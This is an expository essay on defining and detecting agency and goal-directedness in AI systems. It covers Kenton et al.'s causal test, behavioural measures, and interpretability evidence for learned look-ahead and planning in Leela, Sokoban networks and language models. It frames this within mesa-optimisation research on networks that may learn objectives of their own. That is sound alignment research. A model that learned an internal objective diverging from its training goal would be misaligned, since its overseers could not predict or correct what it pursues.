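| Square-root loop | selection if only the last estimate matters | repeated reactions | yes, within limits |
| Training run | selection | repeated reactions | usually, but perhaps with different weights |
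| Chess program with minimax | both during a game | deliberation | no, though it recovers on the board |
| Route planner | selection | deliberation | no |
| Thermostat | control | repeated reactions | yes, if the data are the latest temperature reading |

Hubinger and colleagues would count the first four as optimisers, but not the thermostat. Yet gradient descent works much more like the thermostat than like the chess program, because it repeatedly corrects one estimate without comparing it with others. Of the five, only the chess program both searches and controls something outside its own memory, and it does so only during a game.

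## Whether its choices respond to their consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that wants the most profit fits this definition, because it would set a different price if it found out that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock can be exactly the right size to block a water pipe, just as the firm's price can be exactly right for profit, but the rock is not an agent because it would stay the same size if someone fitted a wider pipe.

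Applying the definition means changing what a system's choices lead to, in reality or in a thought experiment, and checking whether the choices change. The definition doesn't mention search, an explicit objective or a living body.

### A mouse on ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy. The mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise.

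A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese in two ways. It can land on the right with the cheese there, or slip to the left on one of the rare occasions when the cheese is there instead:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the probability of cheese on the right falls to 0.1, choosing right succeeds only 30% of the time, so an informed mouse switches to the left. Changing the ice can have the same effect:

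| Chance of landing where it chose | Chance of cheese on the right | Choosing right succeeds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | right |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 50% | either |

A clockwork mouse that always goes right does as well as a real mouse in the first row, so only the second or third row can distinguish them.

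The mouse has to know that the cheese has moved, for instance from going through the grid many times with the cheese in its new place. If someone secretly moved the cheese for a single round, even the cleverest mouse would still go to the right.

### From experiments to a graph

Kenton and colleagues describe the example with three variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. The choice affects the position, which affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. Each variable also has a "mechanism variable", which sets how it depends on the others. The mechanism for the position is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. Picking up the mouse and putting it on the left changes its position once, but salting the ice changes the mechanism for its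 position in every round, so the mouse can learn about the change and adapt.

The procedure for discovering agents then works as follows:

1. Take two variables, hold all the others fixed, and change one of the pair. If the other one responds, draw an arrow to it. Do this for every pair, mechanisms included.
2. For each arrow between mechanisms, cut off everything that the first variable affects. If the response continues, that variable matters for its own sake and not just as a means.
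3. Cut off everything that the responding variable affects. If the response now stops, it happened because of its consequences.
4. If an arrow passes both checks, count the variable it points to as a decision and the variable it comes from as a utility, meaning something the agent values. Decisions and utilities that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

In the first step, the mouse's decision rule responds both to the ice and to where the cheese tends to be. If someone then gives out the cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to the ice, so the ice mattered only as a means. Getting the cheese passes the second step because it affects nothing further in this model. If someone carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses, it also stops responding to the cheese's location, so it was choosing for the sake of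 where it would end up. A puddle on the ice would fail this last check, because it would grow and shrink with the temperature even if doing so had no effect on anything.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct graph under five assumptions. Two of these are that every agent always makes the best choice available and always breaks ties in the same way. Without the second, a mouse that switched sides at random in the last row of the table would seem to be responding to the ice. The proof therefore covers only ideal agents. When an assumption fails, the procedure can give the wrong result. For example, if a person and a robot share a single goal, it merges them into one agent. Like other judgements of agency, its result depends on which variables the analyst includes.

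### Reversing the effect of an update

The test is easy to try on the square-root loop. Suppose a fault reverses the loop's instructions, so that an instruction to add 0.2 to the estimate subtracts 0.2 instead. With a step size of 0.05 and a start at 1.0, the run goes like this:

| Estimate x | Score f(x) | Instructed change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 1.00 | +0.200 | −0.200 |
| 0.800 | 1.85 | +0.218 | −0.218 |
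| 0.582 | 2.76 | +0.193 | −0.193 |
| 0.389 | 3.42 | +0.144 | −0.144 |
| 0.245 | 3.76 | +0.095 | −0.095 |

The estimate moves towards 0, where the score is 4, and the instruction is to increase it every time. Fixed gradient descent doesn't adapt, so it fails the test.

A slightly different program passes this test. At each iteration it tries an instruction to add 0.1 and an instruction to subtract 0.1, and keeps whichever gives the better (lower) score. Normally, adding takes the estimate from 1.0 to 1.1, with a score of 0.62, and subtracting takes it to 0.9, with a score of 1.42, so the program keeps the addition. When the fault swaps the effects of the two instructions, the instruction to subtract takes the estimate to 1.1, so the program keeps that one. It then reaches 1.4, the closest it can get with steps of this size, by sending the opposite instructions.

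The difference can be even smaller. A program can measure the slope by nudging the estimate and seeing how the score changes, instead of calculating it from a formula. When the estimate is 1.0, an instruction to add 0.01 normally gives a slope of −3.98, close to the exact −4. With the fault, the nudge goes the wrong way and the measured slope is +4.02, so the program sends the opposite instruction and the estimate rises as it should. In normal conditions this program and Flint's produce nearly identical estimates, so only running them with the fault shows that this one depends on what its updates do.

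None of these programs responds to what a user does with the answer. Suppose a carpenter uses the printed number to cut a diagonal brace for a frame one metre square. If a worn saw starts cutting every brace a centimetre short, the most useful number to print would be 1.424. The carpenter may notice and adjust the saw, but all three programs will still search for the square root of two. By this test, the programs can at most have the goal of getting a good score, not of making a frame that fits.

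### How a search program finds out

A chess program's choices respond to a change only once the change is in its world model. Suppose the organisers of a tournament decide that the player who gets checkmated wins. The program will keep choosing moves that aim at checkmating its opponent until somebody enters the new rule. After that, the same search will produce very different moves. The square-root loop lacks this advantage, because someone would have to change the update formula itself.

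The program also doesn't adjust when its opponent changes. Against someone who replied at random, a minimax program would keep playing the cautious move A from the earlier example. Someone would have to enter the new information, which is more like giving the mouse a written notice than letting it learn on the ice. Kenton and colleagues allow for telling people about a change in words, so editing a program's model arguably counts as informing it. But it could also count as redesigning the program, and the definition doesn't settle which it is.

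The choice of what to compute can pass the test without outside help. In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues apply their method to a bandit algorithm and find that the choice of slot machine is a decision and the payout is its utility. A chess program that uses UCT chooses which games to simulate in much the same way. If a change to the simulator made move B win more often, the program would soon simulate B more, because the new results would raise B's average.

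A route planner with current traffic data also adapts, since it switches from the back road to the motorway when a jam on the motorway clears. But it doesn't adapt to how drivers respond to the route it shows. If a driver always takes whichever road the planner doesn't show, the best route to show while the motorway is jammed is the motorway. The planner will still show the back road, and the driver will end up in the jam.

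### Training runs and frozen policies

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to reinforcement learning and conclude that the training process is an agent, because training in a different environment would produce a different policy. The trained policy generally does not qualify, because once its weights are frozen, it keeps behaving the same way even if its actions start having different effects.

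Kenton and colleagues treat thermostats in the same way. If a heater began to cool the room instead of warming it, an existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But designers who knew about this change would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. They consider this an important insight because simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them.

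Whether a training run's choices respond to their consequences depends on which consequences someone changes. If someone swaps the two category labels before training the network that sorts ten drilling sites, the run will produce a network that gives the opposite answers, so the answers adapt to how the objective scores them. If a fault reverses every change to the weights, the run will increase the error, as the square-root loop did. So a training run can be an agent with respect to the network's answers without being one with respect to its own updates.

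The verdict on frozen policies also needs a qualification. Miehling and colleagues base their "functional agency" on Kenton and colleagues' definition, but they count a system as adapting whether it updates its own parameters, as some robotic grippers do when a finger stops responding properly, or only uses its context, as a language model does. If a web page swaps its "next" and "back" buttons, for example, a model that sees the wrong page come up may press the other button from then on.

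The model can respond to the consequences of its choices even though it follows one fixed policy, which maps everything it has seen to its next action. The same is true of the mouse, whose way of learning may stay constant while its choices change. Whether a system responds depends on whether information about the change reaches it in time to affect what it does. That information can't reach the drilling network after training, because the network receives only two coordinates.

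*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) defines agency as the capacity to act on predictions, and treats learning from interaction and adapting as parts of intelligence rather than agency. By these definitions, current AI systems have agency but lack intelligence. The paper also proposes a measure, "bi-predictability", the fraction of the total information in a system's observations, actions and outcomes that they share. It can't exceed one half in a system that obeys classical physics, and it is lower still once the system selects actions. Under the paper's definition of agency, a frozen policy that acts on predictions can be an agent, so part of the disagreement is about whether the word "agency" should cover adaptation.

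### A component that only produces estimates

Some reinforcement learning systems have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring. The critic outputs its estimates as a list of numbers and never acts on the environment itself. The actor picks the action with the highest number.

Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 3 and the right lever gives 5. A well-trained critic outputs (3, 5), and the actor pulls the right lever. If the right lever's reward drops to 1, further training changes the critic's output to (3, 1), and the actor switches to the left. But if somebody holds the critic's output at (3, 5), the actor keeps pulling the right lever whatever reward it gives, because the actor responds only to the critic's output.

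Kenton and colleagues therefore count the critic as an agent. Its decision is the list of estimates, and its utility is the negative squared difference between the estimate for the chosen action and the reward that follows. The actor is a second agent, whose utility is the critic's estimate for the action it picks. In a coarser description that leaves out the estimates, the actor and critic are a single agent that pulls levers to get reward.

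So on this test, a component can be an agent even if everything it directly produces is internal. But the test is broad enough that a weather model and its training process also form an agent, with the goal of keeping errors small, although most people would call that prediction.

The estimates can still have large effects outside the critic. If the left lever always gives a reward of 3, and the right one gives 0 or 10 with equal probability, accurate estimates are 3 for the left and 5 for the right. The actor then pulls the right lever, and the critic's squared error is 25 every time. If the critic instead estimated 2 for the right lever, the actor would pull the left one and the error would be zero. A critic that perfectly maximised the utility in Kenton and colleagues' model would therefore understate the value of the unpredictable lever. Ordinary critic training doesn't search for estimates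 that reduce error by changing the actor's choice, because it only moves the estimate for the action taken towards the reward received.

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a mistaken graph of the same system, which they credit to Paul Christiano. The graph shows the critic as the only agent and the actor as a fixed part of the machinery. A standard analysis of this graph leads to the false conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence the environment or the reward. The conclusion is false because the system as a whole chooses actions for the reward they bring.

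### Judging from behaviour alone

Changing how the world works is often impractical, so other researchers have tried to recognise agents from what they ordinarily do. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two descriptions of a system. A "device" description lists how it responds to each input, and an "agent" description gives a goal that it pursues, with some mistakes. They start with equal odds and apply Bayes' rule, so that

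P(agent) = L(agent) / (L(agent) + L(device))

where each L is the probability that the description gives to the observed behaviour.

The test case was a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions used only the last move and what was in front of the triangle. The agent descriptions gave it the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The results below are negative natural logarithms of L, so a lower number means a better prediction.

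| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 makes the agent description more than 900 times as likely. The triangle that took 66 steps also counts as an agent, because it would be hard to reach that balloon by accident.

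These results depend on which goals the researchers allowed. "Avoid the walls" was not on the list, so the wall-following triangle could not count as an agent with that goal. Another triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It scored 64.5 as a device. As an agent, it scored 30.3 if the description allowed changes of goal and 92.1 if it didn't, so whether it counts as an agent depends on whether such changes are allowed.

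Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which can play at a high level without search. They think there is a strong case for describing the network as an agent, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights. Kenton and colleagues' definition suggests that a frozen network is not an agent. Both views can be useful. "It wants to win" predicts good moves in an ordinary game, but if the rules changed so that the smaller territory won, a frozen network would keep playing for the larger one.

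A general program for finding the best way to reach a goal, combined with the goal, is itself a rule for turning inputs into outputs, so it is also a device description. If descriptions are judged only by length, the agent description can therefore be shorter than the device description by at most the length of that general program. Orseau and colleagues also consider a weighting that penalises long computations, which would matter for a large training run.

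#### Two objections

Kenton and colleagues object that this approach can't work when a system has very few possible behaviours. If a mouse makes one choice between left and right, no description of its goal can be shorter than "it goes right".

They also object that the approach looks only at what a system actually does, so it may mistake an accidentally optimal system, such as the rock in the pipe, for an agent. The two versions of gradient descent are a more convincing example than the rock, which has a very short device description ("it stays where it is"). One version calculates the slope and the other measures it, and no observer could reliably tell from their ordinary estimates which one would still work despite the fault.

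### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score for how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. They call this maximum entropy goal-directedness, because the prediction assumes nothing about the system beyond the goal and how well the system achieves it.

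In their example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The prediction gives each choice a weight of e^(β × utility), where a higher β means a more competent mouse. The best fit here is β = ln 2, which gives weights of 2 and ½, or probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The score is then the average log probability under this prediction minus the log probability of a random guess:

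(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a small grid with a cliff and wind that sometimes pushes the player towards it. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was one square, 21.4 with two squares, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. The score mostly fell as the goal widened because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying. When the method searched for the goal that best fitted the policy, the score stayed between 32 and 36, since the policy still headed for the nearest goal squares. This search isn't guaranteed to find the best-fitting goal, and in the one-square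 case it returned 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the known goal.

#### Internal goals get the benefit of the doubt

The score is always zero for an outcome that the system can't affect, so the square-root program scores zero for the goal of a frame that fits if nobody reads its answer. But if the carpenter uses the answer, the frame fits only if the number is right, so the program could get a high score for that goal even though it would never adjust to it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem, which is that they measure a system only in its usual circumstances. They suggest combining their measure with changes of the kind that Kenton and colleagues propose.

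One of their theorems applies to procedures that act on their own data. It covers any system whose choices can affect a later outcome only through some intermediate result. If all possible goals about each are allowed, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate result as for the later outcome. The program affects the frame only through the printed number, so its ordinary behaviour alone can never be stronger evidence of a goal about frames than of a goal about numbers. This doesn't prove that the program has no goal about frames.

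At the other extreme, any policy without randomness gets the highest possible score for the goal of producing exactly the outputs it produces. Gradient descent would therefore get the highest score if a researcher measured it against its own updates, but the researcher would learn nothing from the result. The same would happen with a language model measured against its own text.

MacDermott and colleagues also criticise the causal test because it relies on an analyst to say which variables are mechanisms. In the mouse example, Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only if somebody has labelled the mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues' own score doesn't need these labels and is easier to compute, although computing it still requires the ability to run different policies in the environment.

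### Whether there is a right answer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Suppose a mouse is in a grid that contains no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse looking for cheese may behave exactly like one wandering about. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is also the highest possible score in this grid, so it doesn't show that the mouse isn't looking for cheese.

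That result seems reasonable if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues say it does, because a mouse's behaviour in an empty grid provides little evidence of what it wants.

Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that heads for cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. Similarly, when the square-root loop starts from 1.0, it behaves as if its goal were to find the positive square root of two, any number whose square is two, or any place where the slope is zero. Its results from −1.0 and from exactly zero rule out the first two, but there will always be more detailed goals that fit every experiment so far.

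Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that watch each other. What one mouse should do depends on what it expects the other to do, and the other is also reasoning about it. With more choices and players, the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

### Measures for language models

A language model can fail at a task because it isn't able to do it or because it doesn't make full use of its abilities. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) counts only the second kind of failure against a model's goal-directedness. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe the method, researchers first estimate a model's abilities in controlled settings and then calculate how well it could do the task if it used them fully. Suppose a task has two steps, and a model gets each right 90% of the time when tested separately. If the errors are independent, it should complete the whole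 task 81% of the time, so a result of 60% would suggest that it isn't fully using its abilities. Most of the models tested, which came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed on the four main tasks. These models date from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to the causal test by changing the agent's environment and observing how the agent's behaviour changed. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with goals that were only steps towards another goal. It did worse on harder tasks, and irrelevant details that looked like goals affected its behaviour. Inferring a goal from behaviour is therefore risky, since a system can respond to a change that makes no difference to its goal.

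*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, describes a third approach, a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that draws on American court decisions about intent. The protocol rates a system's purpose from 0, for a purely reactive system, to 4, for one that sustains self-directed agency across different contexts. Evaluators check, among other things, whether a system keeps its goal when someone tries to redirect it. This complements the causal test, which measures changes in behaviour. The mouse passes both if it goes left when the cheese moves and still seeks cheese.

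### Verdict on the examples

| | Change in what its choices lead to | Does it adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root loop with a slope formula | a fault reverses each update | no |
| Square-root loop that measures the slope | a fault reverses each update | yes |
| Training run | someone swaps the labels | yes, in the network's answers |
| Training run | a fault reverses each weight change | no |
| Chess program | the player who gets checkmated wins | only if someone enters the new rule |
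| Chess program with UCT | simulated games go differently | yes, in what it simulates next |
| Route planner | a traffic jam clears | yes, with current traffic data |
| Thermostat | the heater starts to cool | no |

Several of these procedures respond to the consequences of their choices, and for some, those consequences are entirely internal. But the square-root program doesn't respond to what the carpenter does with its answer, and the route planner doesn't respond when a driver ignores its route. By this test, these procedures can be agents with respect to their own scores or data, while the people who use them pursue goals in the wider world.

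## Finding search inside a trained network

A trained chess network may play a winning sacrifice because it has computed the next few moves, or because it has learned that a sacrifice is usually the right move in similar positions. Its moves can be the same either way. Anyone can read the square-root loop's code and see that it never compares two estimates, but a trained network has no such code, only learned weights.

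*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* argued that, although the best chess programs of the time used a search that programmers had written, a plain network trained to play well would plausibly have to learn something like tree search. The network would then contain a learned internal optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, which is an optimisation procedure that arises inside a trained model without anyone programming it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues describe TreeQN, a network designed to run a tree search over its own internal representation of a game to estimate the value of each action. They suggest that an ordinary network could learn a similar algorithm.

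To show that a network has learned to search for its own ends, researchers need evidence for three separate claims:

- The network represents future states, such as its next move but one.
- It compares alternatives.
- It selects among them by an objective of its own, which may differ from the one used in training.

A chess player who has memorised an opening knows the next five moves without comparing alternatives. Similarly, evidence that a network represents future moves isn't evidence that it compares alternatives.

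### Probes and interventions

A network's "activations" are the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. Once the network is trained, researchers can train a second, small model, called a probe, to predict something from those activations. If a probe can predict the network's later moves, the activations probably contain information about those moves.

However, the probe might have computed the moves itself. The best move depends only on the position, so a powerful enough probe would be another chess program. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with probes trained on the raw input or on a network with random weights.

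Even a good probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs may also encode the colour of the sofa in its activations, even though that colour never affects its answer. To test whether a network uses the information, researchers intervene on the activations and see whether the output changes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes several ways to do this: set a unit to zero, replace part of the computation with a simpler one, or "patch" in an activation from a run on a different input. The networks it considers have no internal randomness, so if the input stays the same, any change in the output comes from the intervention.

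*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) illustrates the two methods with Othello-GPT, a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello from a list of earlier moves. Probes could read the state of the board from the network's activations, but similar probes failed on an untrained network. When researchers altered the internal representation of the board but not the list of moves, the predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board. This is strong evidence that the network uses a representation of the current board, but not that it plans.

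An intervention can also change the output merely by disrupting the network. A convincing experiment therefore includes a comparison, such as a random change of the same size, and checks that the output changes in the predicted direction.

### Gradient descent inside a single run

Some of the early evidence for learned optimisers came from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer can learn from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. For instance, given the pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, it may correctly map 3 to 6. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed that transformers do this by running gradient descent within a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output).

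Suppose the rule to learn is y = wx, and w starts at 0. With a step size of 0.3, one step of gradient descent on those two examples gives

w = 0.3 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) / 2 = 1.5

and so a prediction of 4.5 for x = 3. A transformer's attention layer can get the same number without ever storing w. It multiplies the new input by each example's input, which gives 3 and 6, uses the results to weight the examples' answers, and adds them up:

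0.15 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 4.5

The 0.15 is the step size divided by the number of examples. A second layer can carry out a second step, which brings w to 1.875 and the prediction to about 5.6.

This arithmetic shows only that an attention layer *could* do gradient descent. To see whether training would produce such a layer, von Oswald and colleagues trained one on regression problems and compared it with a hand-built version on 10,000 new problems. The two layers made almost the same predictions. After a correction for scale, a layer that used the average of their weights performed equally well. Both layers also got worse in the same way on inputs from outside the training range. This is better evidence that they use the same algorithm than matching answers on familiar problems, because different algorithms often fail differently.

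Deeper transformers did better than plain gradient descent and closely matched a variant that also transforms the input data at each step. When the inputs and answers were given as separate items, a two-layer transformer matched only one step of gradient descent, apparently because it used its first layer to pair each input with its answer.

The experiments used small transformers and simple regression problems. Most used a simplified form of attention, and the match was worse with the standard form. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extended the hypothesis to networks trained to predict the next item in a sequence. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proved that a transformer trained this way learns to perform one step of gradient descent when the data meet a certain condition, but that in general it will not perform plain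 gradient descent. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers disagree about which algorithm transformers learn even for linear regression.

The regression transformer has no future states to represent. It also compares no alternatives, because each layer computes one correction, as the square-root loop does. It has an objective of a sort, the error on the examples in its input, but each layer uses only the slope of that error. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski calls learning algorithms that emerge without anyone trying to produce them "mesa-learning", which describes the regression transformer better than "search" does.

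### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess engine that normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test what it has stored about a particular square.

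The researchers wanted positions that are hard to solve by pattern recognition. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller version of it could not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, the information it has stored about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

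For each puzzle, the researchers altered the position slightly, for instance by adding or removing a piece. They chose alterations that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network, so that the difference would probably involve more than simple patterns. They then patched the activations for one square from the altered position into a run on the original.

In layer 10, patching the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential unrelated square in each puzzle reduced them by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

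They also found a connection that seems to carry information from the second move's square back to the first's. It is one of about 1.5 million attention weights, yet setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted the square of the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of Leela.

These results are strong evidence that Leela represents future moves and uses them. The results come from difficult puzzles that Leela solves, many of which involve sacrifices, and may not hold for ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several lines.

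In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) went further and found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far varies greatly with the position, and found evidence that it processes several possible sequences of moves. This makes Leela's computation more like search, but a network could represent two lines of play and still choose between them by a rule that ignores the positions they lead to.

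#### Finding the right move and playing another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give a reason to take that possibility seriously. They applied Leela's output stage to its intermediate layers, which shows what the network would play if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer produced the winning move but the full network played a different move. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

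Look-ahead was still working in these positions, since patching and probes gave much the same pattern as before, though the patching effects were somewhat smaller. The late layers, however, increasingly favoured safe moves. When the researchers steered the network against this tendency, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The late layers are still very useful overall. In a tournament between layers, the full network was rated 2268, against 1670 for a version cut off one layer earlier. But their general tendency to favour safe moves can override a correct calculation.

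Leela also has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97.0% of these puzzles, this estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move Leela chose. So at least in these positions, the network without its external search doesn't select moves by comparing its estimates for the positions they lead to.

Leela's ability to look ahead is less surprising given its training. The network learned to choose moves by imitating the results of a tree search that programmers had written. Looking ahead helps it imitate that search, so it can learn to do this without acquiring a separate goal of winning.

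### Planning routes in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no search or world model built in. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

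Their probes predicted, for each square of the 8 × 8 board, whether the player would later push a box off that square and in which direction. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for the square, but it did far better than a similar probe applied to the raw board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when the network had five extra time steps before it could move, as one would expect if the network used the time to improve its plan.

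To test whether the network acts on these routes, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table gives the share of levels that the network solved by the long route when they changed its final layer.

| | Patterns from the probe | Random patterns |
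|---|---|---|
| Player walks the long way | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Player pushes a box the long way | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network therefore acts on the routes it represents. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, consisting of individual examples in which the network first represented an impossible route and then replaced it.

#### How the routes compete

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how a similar Sokoban network builds and chooses its routes. The network stores them in "path channels", which are grids with one number per square. A high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. When the researchers cleared the stored values in 59 path channels, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Clearing 37 other channels reduced it by only 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 path channels chosen at random.

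Fixed connections extend the routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a route hits a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it, which leaves room for another. If two routes from the same box both work, their channels suppress each other until only the slightly stronger route remains. Cutting the connections between the two channels left both routes active. This is direct evidence that the network has alternatives and a mechanism for selecting one.

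The procedure also seems fairly general. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after the researchers made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting weights.

It is less clear whether the network selects by an objective of its own. In training, the network loses 0.1 points per step, so shorter routes score higher. The path channels don't record how long a route is. The network tends to choose a short route because its two ends meet sooner. If each end grows by one square per cycle, a six-square route joins up after three cycles and a ten-square route after five. Taufeeque and colleagues used this timing difference to make the network take the longer of two paths.

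They conclude that the network is a learned internal optimiser that behaves as an agent, and that the numbers in its path channels serve as a learned measure of value. The first half of the mechanism supports this conclusion, since routes to targets gain strength and blocked routes lose it. But the network favours short routes because they finish first, not because it compares route lengths. The same numbers are also both the plan and its score, so there is no separate objective that an engineer could replace. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and whether this network meets it depends on how loosely one reads "explicitly".

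### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In 2025 Anthropic examined how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". Patterns of activation associated with "rabbit" were already present at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the model could have written most of the line before selecting a rhyme.

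Suppressing those patterns made the model end the line with "habit" instead and changed words earlier in the line. When the researchers added patterns for a different word, such as "green", in 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word in 70% of them.

*What's the plan?* (2026) divides planning a rhyme into two stages. In forward planning, the model represents the rhyme at the end of the first line. In backward planning, it chooses the words in between to make that rhyme possible. The paper reports evidence of this from 23 open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights.

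*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) measured the second stage by changing the represented rhyme and checking how soon the new line departed from the original. In models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, the change had no more effect than the ordinary randomness of generating text, but in models with 8 and 14 billion, its effect was larger.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning only if its representation of a future word helps cause both that word and the context that prepares for it. Some models met this standard in simple sentences. For example, a representation of "accountant" made them write "an" instead of "a". In rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large models seldom planned far ahead. A model can identify the sound a line should end on without doing much to arrange the whole line to reach it, which is harder.

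These experiments give good evidence that some language models represent a future word and use it. The evidence that they compare candidate words is weaker. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both available, but a language model always gives some probability to many words, and the experiments don't show the model estimating how good the line would be with each. They also don't identify an objective the model might use to compare them. Current models are much larger than the open ones in these tests and may plan further ahead.

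### One agent or two

The learned optimiser inside the regression transformer is a poor candidate for a second agent within the network. It turns some examples into a prediction and stops when the forward pass ends. It receives no information about how the prediction is used. One can draw a boundary around it, but it is then like a person's mental multiplication, which serves whatever the person is doing. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise say that solving a regression in this way doesn't amount to agentic behaviour.

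The Sokoban planner has a much better claim to being a decision-making agent, because it selects actions that change the game. In levels where walls appear and disappear, Bush and colleagues found examples of the network changing its plan, so its choices respond to where a push would lead. However, its knowledge of what a push does is stored in fixed connections. If boxes suddenly moved the opposite way, the network might well keep planning with the old rule, as a frozen policy would.

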